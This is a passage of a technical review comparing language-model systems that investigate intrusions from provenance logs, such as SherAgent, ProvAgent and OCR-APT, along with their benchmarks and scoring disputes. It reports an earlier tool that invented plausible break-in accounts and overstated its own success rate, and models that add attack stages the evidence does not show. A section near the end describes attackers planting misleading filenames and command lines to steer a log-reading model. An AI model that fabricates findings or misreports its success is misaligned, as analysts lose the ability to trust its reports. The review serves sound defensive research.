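OCR-APT's TRACE report adds lateral movement and data exfiltration to the official account, apparently to fill gaps. The published version, which Aly and colleagues simplified, names both stages in its summary but has no section on either. The closest it comes to evidence is a line in the table of indicators, which says that connections to one address "may indicate" one or the other. The summary for OpTC 51 also mentions data exfiltration, which is not in the official list of stages. The prompts may encourage such additions, since one asks for an indicator that could help uncover additional stages.

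Dai and colleagues argue that analysts can recognize and discard false alerts because investigating them will not produce a complete attack chain. A model that fills gaps could also undermine this safeguard by making a false alert look complete. And a real attack may be incomplete because the attacker failed or is still at work, so discarding it would be a serious mistake.

A missing stage is more useful as a reason to search, and ProvAgent uses it this way when it generates hypotheses about what else the attacker did. A simple precaution when labeling stages would be to let the model answer "not observed" for any stage and require at least one specific event for each stage it reports.

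## Letting the model query the graph and follow leads

So far, a detector or a fixed procedure has decided what the analyst model reads. Suppose the model is given a fragment in which `vUgefal` connects to 61.167.39.128, and it has to explain how the program got onto the machine. If the fragment doesn't include the event that created the file, the model can only guess. A model that can query the logs could look up which process wrote `/tmp/vUgefal` and trace back from there to Nginx.

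OCR-APT, the system Aly and colleagues built, queries the graph to a limited extent, looking up three indicators after its first report. The lookup happens only once and always takes the same form, so the model can't follow up on the results.

Letting the model choose its own queries creates new problems. A query about a busy process can return thousands of events, and the model has to decide when it has searched enough. Mistakes also accumulate because each result affects the next query. A model that picks the right lead 95% of the time has about a 70% chance of picking the right one seven times in a row.

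### How SherAgent searches

Li, Shen and colleagues (2026, *SherAgent*) developed their system with the security operations centre of a large internet company, the team that handles its security alerts. (A different research group built CLIProv.) In a random sample of 596 alerts, most attacks had 3 to 10 steps and ended within four hours, though a few lasted up to a month. An analyst needs 10 to 20 minutes to investigate one alert.

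SherAgent works backward from an alert to the point where the attacker got in. It stores the logs in a database and repeats these steps:

1. **Query.** The model chooses what to trace and fills in a prepared query template with a name and a time limit.
2. **Widen.** If the query finds nothing useful, the model loosens it in prescribed ways, such as dropping a file's extension or searching for the folder that contained it.
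3. **Filter.** The model picks up to three events that seem most likely to advance the investigation.
4. **Update.** SherAgent adds these events to an investigation tree, which marks each branch as new, under investigation or finished. The model then reviews the whole tree and removes branches with no causal connection to the attack.
5. **Stop or continue.** The model compares the tree with a list of conditions for a solved case. If none applies, it chooses another new branch.

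The templates prevent the model from writing queries that return far too much of the database, but the model still has to interpret the events. For example, if a process reads a file while stealing data, the model should trace the process, but if it reads an archive to unpack it, the model should find out where the archive came from.

SherAgent's stopping conditions cover five ways an attacker can get in: a downloaded file, an exploited vulnerability, a guessed password, remote commands sent through security software, and a compromised supplier. A download counts as solved if, for instance, a browser created the file and the log contains the web address. If SherAgent runs out of branches without meeting a condition, it reports that the investigation failed.

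Li and colleagues chose the limit of three events by experiment. Keeping only one event was more accurate but required more queries, while keeping more than three reduced accuracy without reducing the number of queries.

### From a Python alert to a downloaded archive

One of their examples begins with an alert that Python had contacted a malicious address from a Windows computer. SherAgent traced it as follows:

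1. It asked what had started Python and found PowerShell, which Windsurf, a code editor, had started. This was normal activity, so SherAgent left that branch.
2. Python's command line showed that it was running a script, so SherAgent looked for the script's origin. The command line also revealed that someone had renamed a text file, `domains.md`, to `domains.py`.
3. The log named Explorer, the Windows file manager, as the program that had created `domains.md`. This didn't explain where the file came from.
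4. SherAgent searched for the name without its extension and again found nothing useful.
5. It then searched for the parent folder, `Revit`. This turned up an archive, `Revit.zip`, and showed that the download program `aria2` had created it.
6. Several network addresses could have been the source of the download. SherAgent compared the full web addresses and identified the right one.

The log had no record of Python executing the script, so a program that followed only recorded edges would have stopped at Explorer. The company's earlier language-model tool found the script, but its queries returned every field in the log. It missed the renaming and then searched without direction until it failed.

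### Repairing broken chains

Gaps like this affected 11.4% of the company's cases. Recording software may discard or merge events to save space, attackers may delete evidence, and some devices produce no logs. The table shows an example of each kind of gap and how often SherAgent recovered the missing evidence.

| What is missing | Example | Repair | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A link | No record that Python executed the script | Read the file's name in the command line and search for it | 93.9% |
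| A process or file | A process whose name is garbled | Search for its process number and the hash (digital fingerprint) of its program | 78.3% |
| An attribute | A file from a USB stick that the user has since removed | Search for other records from the same drive | 88.9% |

The links added by these repairs are less certain than those in a provenance graph. The search for `Revit` found an archive with a matching name, but no recorded event connected the archive to `domains.md`. SherAgent labels such links "potential correlation" in the tree and includes the final tree in its reports, so an analyst can see which links are inferred. However, the model that proposed a link also decides whether to keep it during the review.

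Widening a query can also hide the evidence among irrelevant results. In one failed case, SherAgent searched the folder of a script called `extract.py`, got a large number of temporary files, and never found the archive that the script came from. The model can use the adjustments to loosen a query that returns too little, but SherAgent has no good procedure for one that returns too much.

### Tests against the earlier tool

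Li and colleagues tested SherAgent on 200 cases from the company. Of these, 50 had complete logs, 125 had gaps, and 25 could not be solved from the available logs. Three of the company's analysts helped check the correct answers. SherAgent and the earlier tool each ran three times using DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model. The table also includes OCR-APT and two older systems without language models, DepImpact and ATLAS.

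| System | Solved, complete logs (of 50) | Solved, logs with gaps (of 125) | False success, unsolvable (of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SherAgent | 48–50 | 110–113 | 2–3 |
| Earlier tool | 37–41 | 65–74 | 17–22 |
| DepImpact | 50 | 0 | 8 |
| ATLAS | 22 | 9 | 25 |
| OCR-APT | 13 | 26 | 25 |

On the 175 solvable cases, SherAgent found the correct entry point 92.2% of the time on average, and the earlier tool 61.1%. Both used the same model, so the difference must come from the templates, the tree and the other rules around the model.

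Cases with gaps make up 71% of these 175, far more than their usual share. If they had made up 11.4%, the same success rates would have given about 98% for SherAgent and 74% for the earlier tool. SherAgent's advantage would still be large, but about 23 percentage points instead of 31.

DepImpact had a perfect score on complete logs, but Li and colleagues counted the older systems and OCR-APT as successful if the correct entry point was anywhere in their output, even among wrong ones. DepImpact's error count implies that it also named wrong entry points in 41 of those 50 cases, so an analyst would still have had to pick out the correct one.

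The earlier tool's false claims of success are probably the most worrying result for a company that relies on its reports. Its prompt required evidence from the logs at every stage and prohibited speculation, yet the model still wrote plausible accounts of break-ins that could not be established from the logs. Li and colleagues chose the 25 unsolvable cases because the earlier tool had already claimed success on them, so its 17 to 22 false claims don't show how often it would invent an answer to a typical unsolvable case. SherAgent's two or three false claims are more informative, though it might have made more on cases chosen because of its own earlier false claims.

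SherAgent gave the same result in all three runs in 88.5% of cases, compared with 66.5% for the earlier tool. Some of the earlier tool's consistent results were cases it failed in all three runs.

Li and colleagues repeated the test with three other models:

| Model | Success, SherAgent | Success, earlier tool | SherAgent's cost | SherAgent's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 92.2% | 61.1% | $0.10 | 185 s |
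| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.4% | 55.4% | $0.13 | 358 s |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 85.1% | 59.7% | $0.09 | 109 s |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 85.7% | 58.2% | Self-hosted | 137 s |

Even the weakest result with SherAgent is far better than the best result with the earlier tool. DeepSeek-V3.1 may have an advantage because the company was already using it and the developers may have adjusted their prompts to suit it.

SherAgent also seems to choose leads well. In the cases it solved, which are the only ones Li and colleagues counted, it ranked the right event first 95.4% of the time and in the top three 100% of the time. The 100% figure is close to guaranteed, because SherAgent keeps at most three events at each step and could rarely have solved a case without the right event among them.

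In 61.8% of SherAgent's errors in the tests and in production, the company had already deleted the logs that contained the entry point. Irrelevant log entries caused 33.8%, unsupported judgments by the model only 3.6%, and gaps in the rules for widening a search 0.8%.

Noise and unsupported judgment can be hard to distinguish, though. In one case, SherAgent traced a malicious connection to several Edge browser processes. The log didn't show which one was responsible, so the model chose the process closest in time, which was wrong. A more cautious model would have reported that the log didn't identify the responsible process.

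### Use on real alerts

The company has since used SherAgent on 53,849 alerts. At 10 cents per alert, the investigations would have cost about $5,400. Analysts would have needed roughly 9,000 to 18,000 hours to investigate all the alerts by hand, although they probably would not have looked at every one.

Analysts checked 10 investigations a day, 980 in total, and found more than 96% of them successful (a later section discusses what such spot checks can prove). By comparison, a manual audit in January 2026 found that the earlier tool succeeded in 64.7% of cases, well below its self-reported rate. It is unclear how the analysts scored investigations in which SherAgent correctly reported that it couldn't find the entry point.

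Li and colleagues also surveyed ten of the company's security practitioners. Half said that SherAgent saved them more than 10 minutes per investigation, and the average rating for accuracy and clarity was 4.3 out of 5. The paper's introduction gives the saving as 10 to 20 minutes per case, which overstates what the other half reported. The same ten people carry out the daily spot checks, so they know the system well, but their answers aren't independent of the 96% figure. Nobody timed investigations with and without SherAgent.

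An investigation here succeeds if it finds how the attacker got in. This goal is narrower than that of the reports in earlier sections, which are also meant to cover what the attacker did afterwards. A company that blocks the right download site could still leave the attacker's other programs on the machine.

### ProvAgent's loop of hypothesis and check

ProvAgent tries to reconstruct the whole attack. It divides the work among four roles, each a language model with its own instructions:

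- The **Analyst** decides whether a suspicious process, file or connection is malicious by comparing it with records of harmless activity.
- The **Investigator** examines the events around each confirmed indicator, describes what the attacker did, and proposes neighbouring objects as new leads.
- The **Leader** arranges the confirmed indicators into a kill chain and looks for gaps and for findings that don't fit.
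- The **Reporter** writes the final report.

On CADETS, for example, the detector might flag only `vUgefal`. The Analyst confirms that it is malicious, and the Investigator finds its connection to 61.167.39.128 and proposes the address as a lead. If the Analyst confirms the address too, the Investigator examines its neighbours in turn. Once these leads run out, the Leader might find that the evidence so far doesn't explain how `vUgefal` reached the machine. It proposes that an earlier process delivered the file and asks the other two to check, which could lead them to the shell and Nginx.

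The Leader can also suggest that a confirmed indicator was a mistake. The loop ends when the indicators form a coherent attack or when no remaining hypothesis produces a new indicator.

*ProvAgent* gives the number of known indicators that the system had found before and after this process, using two different models:

| Attack | Detector alone | After investigation, DeepSeek-V3.2 | After investigation, GPT-5.2 | Known indicators |
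|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADETS, 6 April | 2 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| CADETS, 12 April | 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| CADETS, 13 April | 2 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| THEIA, 10 April | 3 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| THEIA, 12 April | 4 | 9 | 16 | 17 |
| Total | 14 | 33 | 40 | 49 |

The investigation more than doubled the number of indicators found with either model, which is good evidence that following leads can make up for a detector that misses most of an attack. The two models found the same number on CADETS, and GPT-5.2's overall advantage comes entirely from the THEIA attack of 12 April. The three days of THEIA logs cost $9.38 to analyze with GPT-5.2 and $1.21 with DeepSeek.

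These figures don't show how many harmless objects the Analyst also confirmed. This matters because an investigation that accepted every neighbour would eventually find all 49 indicators.

In the same test, OCR-APT's investigation reduced the number of known indicators. With DeepSeek, the number fell from 4 to 1 on one CADETS attack and from 9 to 3 on one THEIA attack. The ProvAgent team attributes this to a procedure that can only discard alerts. This is a little unfair because OCR-APT also looks up the neighbours of three indicators. However, those lookups were evidently not enough to replace what it had discarded.

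ProvAgent's stopping rule could also lead it to dismiss a real but incomplete attack. If the leads run out and the attack still makes no sense, the Leader treats the remaining findings as false alarms. SherAgent explicitly reports failure, which is safer because the analyst then knows that the question remains open.

ProvAgent also investigates each day's alerts separately and assumes they all belong to one attack. It could therefore split an attack that lasted several days into unrelated incidents, or mistake two intruders for one. Its developers suggest linking indicators across days and separating simultaneous attacks, but have not yet done either.

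### Do the roles check one another?

The ProvAgent paper argues that separate roles reduce hallucinations because the Analyst must approve every lead. The Analyst is also prompted to treat the Investigator's reasoning only as a hint. But each reported test uses the same underlying model for all four roles.

The Analyst's check on the Investigator's leads is less useful if both roles make the same mistakes. Suppose the Investigator proposes harmless objects as leads in 10% of cases, and the Analyst wrongly approves 10% of those. Then 1% of cases would produce a false indicator. If both roles misread the same activity in the same way, the rate would stay at 10%, but the report would look more reliable because two roles had agreed.

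The roles are somewhat independent because they read different evidence. The Analyst compares an object with harmless examples, and the Leader sees the whole attack. Much of this independence seems to come from the harmless examples, because without them the Analyst kept approving the Investigator's leads. This suggests that separate roles provide little protection when the Analyst has no evidence of its own.

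Using a different model for the Analyst might help, but models from different companies can share a bias. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave five leading models fixed sets of log lines from 51 attack and harmless scenarios. The models tended to flag too much as suspicious, especially unusual names and large volumes of activity. Larger models did not always do better than smaller ones.

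One way to test this would be to run ProvAgent with DeepSeek as the Investigator and GPT-5.2 as the Analyst, then count the false indicators that survive. Another would be to plant harmless leads and measure how often the Analyst rejects them. A simple database check would be more independent than either model for factual questions, such as whether one process started another.

### PROVSEEK: checking claims against the database

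PROVSEEK, described in *LLM-driven Provenance Forensics for Threat Investigation and Detection* (Mukherjee and Kantarcioglu, 2025), uses this kind of check. It starts from published threat reports, as a human threat hunter might. A language model extracts names and addresses from the reports and plans a search. Other tools look these up in the provenance database, retrieve the events around them and connect processes to files and network addresses.

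Every process, file or address that the model proposes must match a record in the database before it reaches the analyst. The evidence includes the event's identifier and type, so the check could catch a false link between two real names, which OCR-APT's filter cannot do.

PROVSEEK limits the number of steps in an investigation. If the results include a recommendation to look further, a follow-up planner allows more steps and turns each new lead into a specific query.

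On the six E3 and E5 datasets from CADETS, THEIA and ClearScope, 65% to 90% of what PROVSEEK identified as malicious was correct (its precision), and it found 77% to 92% of the known indicators (its recall). A simpler agent without the investigation and follow-up tools scored 50% to 60% on both measures, so the tools seem to help considerably. An investigation query took 14 to 23 minutes on average, depending on the model and dataset, which is much longer than SherAgent needs.

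These scores warrant caution. The best are for ClearScope, where ANCHOR did worst. PROVSEEK uses the labels from Orthrus, and ProvAgent excluded ClearScope from its tests, citing several inconsistencies between those labels and DARPA's official account.

The threat reports could also give away the answers. Mukherjee and Kantarcioglu used DARPA's reports on the attacks to generate questions for another test, and they don't make clear whether PROVSEEK could read those reports during the detection test. If it could, it would have been searching for names taken from reports on the same attacks it was supposed to detect, and the test would measure how well it finds known indicators. That is useful for a threat hunter but much easier than discovering an unknown attack.

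The paper also contains some careless errors. One results table has an unfilled placeholder, and the discussion of THEIA presents one model's precision as its recall.

### TRACKAGENT: remembering the attack and knowing when to stop

*The Case for LLM-Enhanced Backward Tracking* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes an early prototype called TRACKAGENT. Three of the paper's four authors also worked on SherAgent. TRACKAGENT starts from a suspicious event and examines the events that led to it, one at a time. For each event, it retrieves related passages from threat reports and ATT&CK, along with definitions of the log's fields. DeepSeek-R1 then classifies the event as part of the attack or unrelated to it.

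TRACKAGENT has two kinds of memory. The first is a one-paragraph running narrative that describes recent events in detail and summarizes older ones. The second is an ordered list of the ATT&CK tactics the model has identified. When the list includes initial access, the model has probably reached the beginning of the attack and should become stricter about adding earlier events.

Wang and colleagues removed each memory in turn on four CADETS attacks:

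| Version | Events in the result | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 37 | 85% | 53% |
| Without the story | 21 | 52% | 58% |
| Without the list of tactics | 125 | 88% | 17% |

The story helps the model recognize later evidence, and the list keeps it from exploring harmless activity. But stopping based on a tactic makes the search vulnerable to the labelling mistakes described in the previous section. On one CADETS attack, the model chose the wrong tactic for a technique that ATT&CK lists under several, so TRACKAGENT misjudged how far back it had traced the attack and stopped too early. Its recall was 63%, compared with at least 90% on the other three attacks.

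Even the paper's showcase example has a questionable label, because the model calls an attacker's malicious update "phishing" but gives it the ATT&CK number for a supply-chain compromise. Both techniques belong to initial access, so the mistake did not affect the stopping rule.

TRACKAGENT also has a numerical rule that ends the search when the attack graph grows too slowly. The published procedure adds one event at a time, so a graph with n events grows by 1/n at each step. A fixed threshold would therefore stop every search at the same size, regardless of the evidence. The final graphs contain between 12 and 73 events, so most searches probably ended for another reason, such as running out of relevant events.

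Recall ranged from 63% to 94% and precision from 42% to 66% across ten attacks from CADETS, OpTC and Aurora (a dataset of automatically generated attacks). Roughly half of the events in a typical result were harmless, but the results are small enough that an analyst could check them fairly quickly. The paper's text gives a precision of up to 85% on OpTC, but its results table shows at most 53%.

Removing the threat reports had almost no effect on the CADETS results. Wang and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-R1 had already learned about these old attacks in training, which would also inflate its other CADETS results.

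### Hierarchies and simpler teams

Clouseau, which Aldaihan, Alotaibi and Maffeis wrote up for a security conference in 2025, uses a hierarchy of language models to sort alerts, connect related evidence and reconstruct a timeline. In a summary in *Conference Publications*, Aldaihan compares the hierarchy to senior investigators guiding junior analysts. He says there that Clouseau will drastically reduce manual work, but he gives no figures and doesn't describe its query tools, memory or stopping rule.

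A simpler arrangement may work better than a hierarchy. *CyberSleuth* (2025) reports that, in investigations of attacks on web applications, specialized models helped sustain the reasoning, but simple coordination worked better than nested layers. Those investigations differ from tracing events through a provenance graph, so the result is only a reason to test Clouseau against a simpler team.

The table compares the four systems whose developers describe these choices in detail.

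| System | Starts from | Memory | Stops when |
|---|---|---|---|
| SherAgent | An alert | Tree of explored and unexplored branches | It finds a recognized entry point or runs out of branches |
| ProvAgent | A day's alerts | Shared store of confirmed indicators and evidence | The attack is coherent or no hypothesis yields anything new |
| PROVSEEK | An analyst's question and threat reports | Evidence from earlier queries | It reaches its limit on steps |
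| TRACKAGENT | A suspicious event | Summary of the story and list of tactics | It runs out of relevant events or the graph grows too slowly |

SherAgent has the strongest evidence of practical value because it is the only system with results from thousands of real alerts. The other results come mostly from old, public attacks, and the systems pursue different goals, so we can't tell from their percentages which one searches best.

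### Leads that an attacker plants

Attackers choose their own filenames and command lines, so they can try to influence any model that reads logs. The risk is greater when the model also chooses the next query. A misleading command line could lead it to follow a harmless branch of the graph, and it might then never retrieve the evidence that would correct the mistake.

An attacker could also exploit the stopping rules by using a browser to download a harmless file with the same name as the malicious one. SherAgent might match the name, find a browser and a web address, and end the investigation. Searching by name makes such decoys easier to plant, but it once helped SherAgent find an earlier download of the same malicious program that a strict trace would have missed.

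Li and colleagues suggest removing the parts of a command line that have no effect and checking each new finding against the investigation tree, but they report no test of either defence. PROVSEEK includes a safety check meant to catch malicious instructions, though Mukherjee and Kantarcioglu exclude attacks on the language model from the threats they consider. A useful test would add decoy files and misleading command lines to solved cases and count how many SherAgent still solved.

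## How accurate the analysts are and why published scores disagree

Published scores for OCR-APT range from perfect to very poor. Its developers report that its detector made no mistakes on CADETS, but in a later test on data from the same machine, it raised more than 80,000 false alarms. Four research teams have scored the system, three while presenting a system of their own.

| Source | What the team scored | Result |
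|---|---|---|
| Aly and colleagues | Nodes flagged on CADETS | Precision 100%, recall 100% |
| Aly and colleagues | Their released CADETS reports | 11/16 indicators, 5/6 stages |
| Zheng and colleagues | The same released reports | 11/16 indicators, 3/16 in a correct stage |
| Zheng and colleagues | A rerun with DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7/16 indicators, 4/16 in a correct stage |
| *ProvAgent* | Nodes flagged in a rerun on CADETS | 53 attack nodes, 83,779 harmless nodes |
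| *ProvAgent* | Rerun reports on the attack of 12 April | 1/7 or 2/7 indicators, depending on the model |
| Li and colleagues | Entry points in 175 company cases | 39/175 correct (22.3%) |

Two teams read the same released reports and both counted 11 of 16 indicators. The figures of five stages and three correct placements are also compatible, because they measure different things. The other differences between the scores need more explanation.

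### Which nodes count as malicious

DARPA's official accounts describe what the attackers did but don't list the malicious nodes, so researchers have to decide for themselves which nodes count as malicious. On CADETS, Aly and colleagues use labels with 12,810 malicious nodes, while ProvAgent uses the labels from Orthrus, which have 68.

The choice of labels alone can ruin a detector's score. A detector that flags exactly the 12,810 nodes in the larger set has 100% precision by those labels. At most 68 of those alarms are correct by the Orthrus labels, which puts its precision at no more than about 0.5%.

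The rerun did even worse. It flagged 83,832 nodes, including 53 of the 68 malicious ones, so its precision was 0.06% and its recall 78%. Even if the flagged nodes included all 12,810 from the larger set, precision by that set's labels would be only 15%, so the detector must have behaved differently in the two tests.

The published scores probably disagree partly because the data differ. The graph in *ProvAgent* has about 268,000 nodes and the one in Aly and colleagues' paper has about 696,000, so the teams probably built their graphs differently or used data from different days. The labels may also have affected training. Aly and colleagues decide when to stop training by the detector's score on a validation set, which can include labelled attacks, so a team with other labels might stop at a different point.

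Other detectors' scores differed just as much between tests. ThreaTrace has a published precision of 90% on CADETS, but in the ProvAgent team's test it flagged 94% of harmless nodes. Kairos flagged nine nodes in that test, none of them malicious. But when Zheng and colleagues ran Kairos on CADETS, it caught every attack window, and their analyst model recovered 13 of 16 indicators from the evidence it selected. A detector that misses the malicious nodes can therefore still direct a language model to the part of the log that contains the attack.

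Researchers also disagree about which time windows contain an attack. Zheng and colleagues changed the existing labels for 17 windows in four datasets, and 14 of those changes relabeled a window as an attack. On E5 CADETS, ANCHOR flagged 23 windows, and 12 of them contained an attack under the new labels, a precision of 52%. If the five windows that Zheng and colleagues relabeled as attacks in that dataset were not counted as attacks, precision would be 30%.

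The label changes may well be correct. Zheng and colleagues tie each one to events in the official reports, such as the attackers reading `/etc/passwd`, and they rescored Kairos with the same labels. But someone else should check the changes, because the labels are also used to score Zheng and colleagues' own system.

### Forgiving errors within two hops

Aly and colleagues follow earlier papers in forgiving some mistakes near an attack. A malicious node the detector missed counts as found if the detector flagged something within two steps of it. A harmless node the detector flagged doesn't count as a false alarm if a malicious node is within two steps.

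Scoring that accepts any flagged node within two steps of the attacker is very lenient around a busy process. On CADETS, the attacker's address, 81.49.200.166, connects to Nginx, and so does every ordinary visitor's address, which puts each visitor two steps from the attacker. A detector could flag every visitor, and none would count as a false alarm. It would also get credit for finding the attacker's address even if it never flagged that address.

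The rule makes some sense because an analyst who investigates a flagged node may notice the attack next to it. But an analyst can't search thousands of neighbours by hand.

Aly and colleagues tested how much the rule matters by scoring OCR-APT and an older detector, Flash, without it:

| Machine | Flash, precision with the rule | Flash, without | OCR-APT, with the rule | OCR-APT, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
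| E3 CADETS | 93% | 65% | 100% | 100% |
| E3 TRACE | 95% | 66% | 100% | 87% |
| E3 THEIA | 92% | 72% | 100% | 98% |

The rule clearly makes Flash look better than it is. It doesn't change OCR-APT's precision on CADETS, so it can't explain why the ProvAgent team got such a different result there.

### Merged indicators and changed models

For the written reports, the drop from 11 of 16 indicators to one or two of seven may be largely due to how indicators are counted. The ProvAgent paper counts repeated information as a single indicator. It gives the example of a process called `test`, which scanned other machines for open ports during an attack on CADETS. Each scanned machine can add an address to the list of indicators, although all the addresses result from one action.

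As an invented example, suppose ten of the 16 indicators were scanned addresses, and a report contained all ten and one other indicator. It would score 11 of 16, but only two of seven if the scan were merged into one indicator. *ProvAgent* doesn't give the score before merging, but it describes OCR-APT as favouring noisy events like port scans and overlooking critical stages.

Merging makes sense when judging whether a report explains an attack, but the unmerged list is more useful for cleaning up a network because someone has to check each scanned machine.

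The ProvAgent team also had trouble running OCR-APT. On other attacks, its reruns produced reports that contained no genuine attacks. The team attributes this to its lack of expertise and leaves those results out, which is candid but casts some doubt on the results it kept. In another of its tables, all four counts for OCR-APT on OpTC machine 501 are identical to ProvAgent's, probably because of a copying error.

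When Zheng and colleagues ran OCR-APT with DeepSeek V4 Flash, they got seven indicators, compared with 11 in the existing reports. The change of model may explain the drop, especially since Aly and colleagues developed their prompts with GPT-4o-mini. But Zheng and colleagues reran the whole system, so something else may have changed too. Running the released code again with GPT-4o-mini would show whether the drop occurs without the change of model. On THEIA, the existing reports and the new run both contained five of seven indicators.

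### A different task, and researchers testing rivals

The 22.3% from Li and colleagues is instead the share of cases in which OCR-APT's output included the point where the attacker got in. Most of the cases had incomplete logs, but this explains little of the low score, because OCR-APT succeeded in only 26% of the cases with complete logs, compared with 21% of the others. The marking was also lenient, because the correct entry point could appear anywhere in an output that averaged 1,168 nodes.

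The training data may have been a bigger problem. Li and colleagues trained OCR-APT separately for each case, using only logs from before the entry point first appeared. If those logs covered a short period, the detector had little chance to learn what was normal. The result suggests that OCR-APT would be a poor choice for sorting a company's daily alerts, but it is weaker evidence of how well the system describes a long attack on a machine it was trained on.

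ANCHOR, ProvAgent and SherAgent each did best overall in their own developers' tests. This can happen without dishonesty, because developers spend months adjusting their own system and perhaps a few days installing someone else's, and they choose a task their system was designed for.

Using a rival system's published scores avoids some of these problems but creates others. When Aly and colleagues reran ThreaTrace on the E3 data, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, averaged 0.595 with a standard deviation of 0.434. ThreaTrace's developers confirmed that it was unstable, so Aly and colleagues used its much higher published scores instead. This favored ThreaTrace, but it put results from different experimental setups in the same table.

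### How much 14 out of 16 can prove

With GPT-4o-mini as the analyst model for both systems, ANCHOR recovered 14 of 16 indicators on CADETS and OCR-APT recovered 11. One way to judge such small numbers is the Wilson interval, which gives the range of underlying success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. If p is the share recovered and n is the number of indicators, the interval is

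(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Result | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ANCHOR on CADETS, 14/16 | 88% | 64% to 97% |
| OCR-APT's released reports, 11/16 | 69% | 44% to 86% |
| OCR-APT with DeepSeek V4 Flash, 7/16 | 44% | 23% to 67% |
| OCR-APT with merged indicators, 2/7 | 29% | 8% to 64% |
| OCR-APT on company cases, 39/175 | 22% | 17% to 29% |

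The first two intervals overlap considerably. Both systems were tested on the same 16 indicators, so a fairer test uses only the indicators that one system found and the other missed. The best case for ANCHOR is that it found everything OCR-APT found plus three more. If the systems were equally good, each of those three would be equally likely to favour either system, and all three would favour the same system one time in four, so even the best case is weak evidence that ANCHOR is better.

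ANCHOR's lead of 14 to 7 when both systems used DeepSeek V4 Flash is stronger evidence. A gap that large would arise by chance about 2% to 7% of the time, depending on how many indicators both systems found.

Even these calculations are too optimistic, because they treat the indicators as independent. An analyst model that identifies `vUgefal` will probably also report the addresses it contacted, and one that overlooks the process may miss them all. If ρ is the average correlation between two indicators, then n indicators carry about as much information as

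n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, which is only a guess, 16 indicators are worth about three. The interval for ANCHOR's score would then run from 33% to 99%.

The number of attacks in a dataset matters more than the number of indicators for predicting how well an analyst will do on the next attack. E3 and E5 contain only a handful of attacks per machine, often variations on the same break-in. Researchers could learn more from 50 different attacks with three indicators each than from three attacks with 50 indicators each.

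### Stricter rules for comparing detectors

*How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* removes several of these sources of disagreement. It compares four neural detectors, including a new one called Theseus, on four E3 machines with a single set of labels.

The labels come from tracing forward from the break-in and backward from the final damage. A process counts as malicious if both traces reach it. A process that only the forward trace reaches is excluded from the evaluation, because nobody can tell whether it took part in the attack. Each detector's alarm threshold is the highest score it gave to harmless validation data, and each detector runs five times with different random starting values.

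The comparison also includes a deliberately crude rule that raises an alarm for any process whose program name or path did not appear in the training data. This rule had the best F1 score on all four machines, and no neural detector, run at its chosen threshold, beat it on average. The rule's scores were low, ranging from 0.006 on FiveDirections to 0.273 on THEIA.

A detector can have high precision and still miss most malicious processes. On CADETS, the VELOX detector had an average precision of 88% but an F1 of 0.007, which implies that it found well under 1% of the malicious processes. An investigator could start from its alarms but would have to find almost all of the evidence for a report elsewhere.

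Random variation between runs was also large. On CADETS, Orthrus had an average precision of 60% with a standard deviation of 55 percentage points. Three runs with perfect precision and two with zero would produce these figures. In that case, researchers who ran Orthrus only once could have honestly published a precision of either 100% or 0%.

The study doesn't test language models, but it suggests that their developers should compare them with the crude rule. ANCHOR's rule for objects without a card is similar to the crude rule, and Zheng and colleagues don't report how many of the 14 indicators a simple list of unfamiliar names would have recovered. A language model should have a clearer advantage against an intruder who uses only programs already on the machine, since the crude rule would miss that attack.

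CADETS is also an odd dataset for testing language models, whose main strength is reading names and commands. Only 24% of the relevant text fields on CADETS are filled in, compared with 87% on THEIA, and nearly 225,000 processes on CADETS share just 130 different command strings. Theseus clearly beat the other neural detectors only on THEIA. Language models may likewise perform better there, though the machines differ in other ways too.

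### Tests on a company's computers

*How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on data from two security services at a large technology company. One service has about 5,000 users on Windows and the other about 10,000 on Linux. Three of its authors also worked on SherAgent, so the two studies are not fully independent.

Detectors trained on one machine often did badly on another. When Xiao and colleagues trained and tested them on the same Windows test machine, the average AUC-ROC was 0.87. It fell to 0.60 after training on a real user's Windows machine, and to 0.49, about the same as guessing, after training on Linux. Xiao and colleagues present this last drop as the general effect of changing platforms, but when they tested on Linux, training on Windows instead of Linux raised the average from 0.51 to 0.64. They think the Windows data helped because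 it was more varied.

The evaluation also used two real attacks. In one, intruders exploited weak database passwords to break into more than 2,000 cloud machines and mine cryptocurrency. They downloaded malware through the Tor anonymity network and disguised their commands with Base64, an encoding that makes text unreadable to a person. The average AUC-ROC was 0.61. Only Nodlink scored well, at 0.92, because the encoded commands looked so unusual, but it also flagged almost 40,000 harmless nodes.

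In the other attack, an intruder was already stealing information when the company began recording, so the baseline was contaminated. Researchers can't normally test this case with DARPA data. The average AUC-ROC was 0.57, but Nodlink did well again, with 0.94, because the malicious activity was still rare in the training data.

When Xiao and colleagues instead trained the detectors on data from a clean test machine, the average fell to 0.53 and Nodlink's score to 0.55. Nodlink flagged about three quarters of the harmless processes because normal activity on the real machine differed from its training data. This is evidence against building a clean baseline in a sandbox, at least one as simple as this, where the training data covered only system startup.

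Real machines also change more than the DARPA machines did. In E3, over 96% of processes had less than 20% new activity in their logs. On one real machine, this was true of only about 65% of processes, and about a fifth had only new activity. On a machine with constantly changing activity, three of the five detectors flagged more than 23% of harmless items over a week. A language model reading those alarms would have far more harmless activity to dismiss than it does on CADETS.

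Xiao and colleagues found the same counting problem that affects merged indicators. In one run on the mining attack, Nodlink correctly flagged 27,329 nodes, but these came from only 112 distinct entities because the same programs ran repeatedly. Its 39,817 false alarms came from 321 entities. Its precision was therefore 41% when counting nodes and 26% when counting entities. The entity figure is probably closer to what an analyst would experience.

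In their paper's one example with a language model, the model decoded a command from the mining attack, identified the mining script and extracted the address of the attackers' server. Most of the detectors failed to use this kind of evidence, but a single example doesn't show how often a model would interpret it correctly.

### Whether the models have already seen the answers

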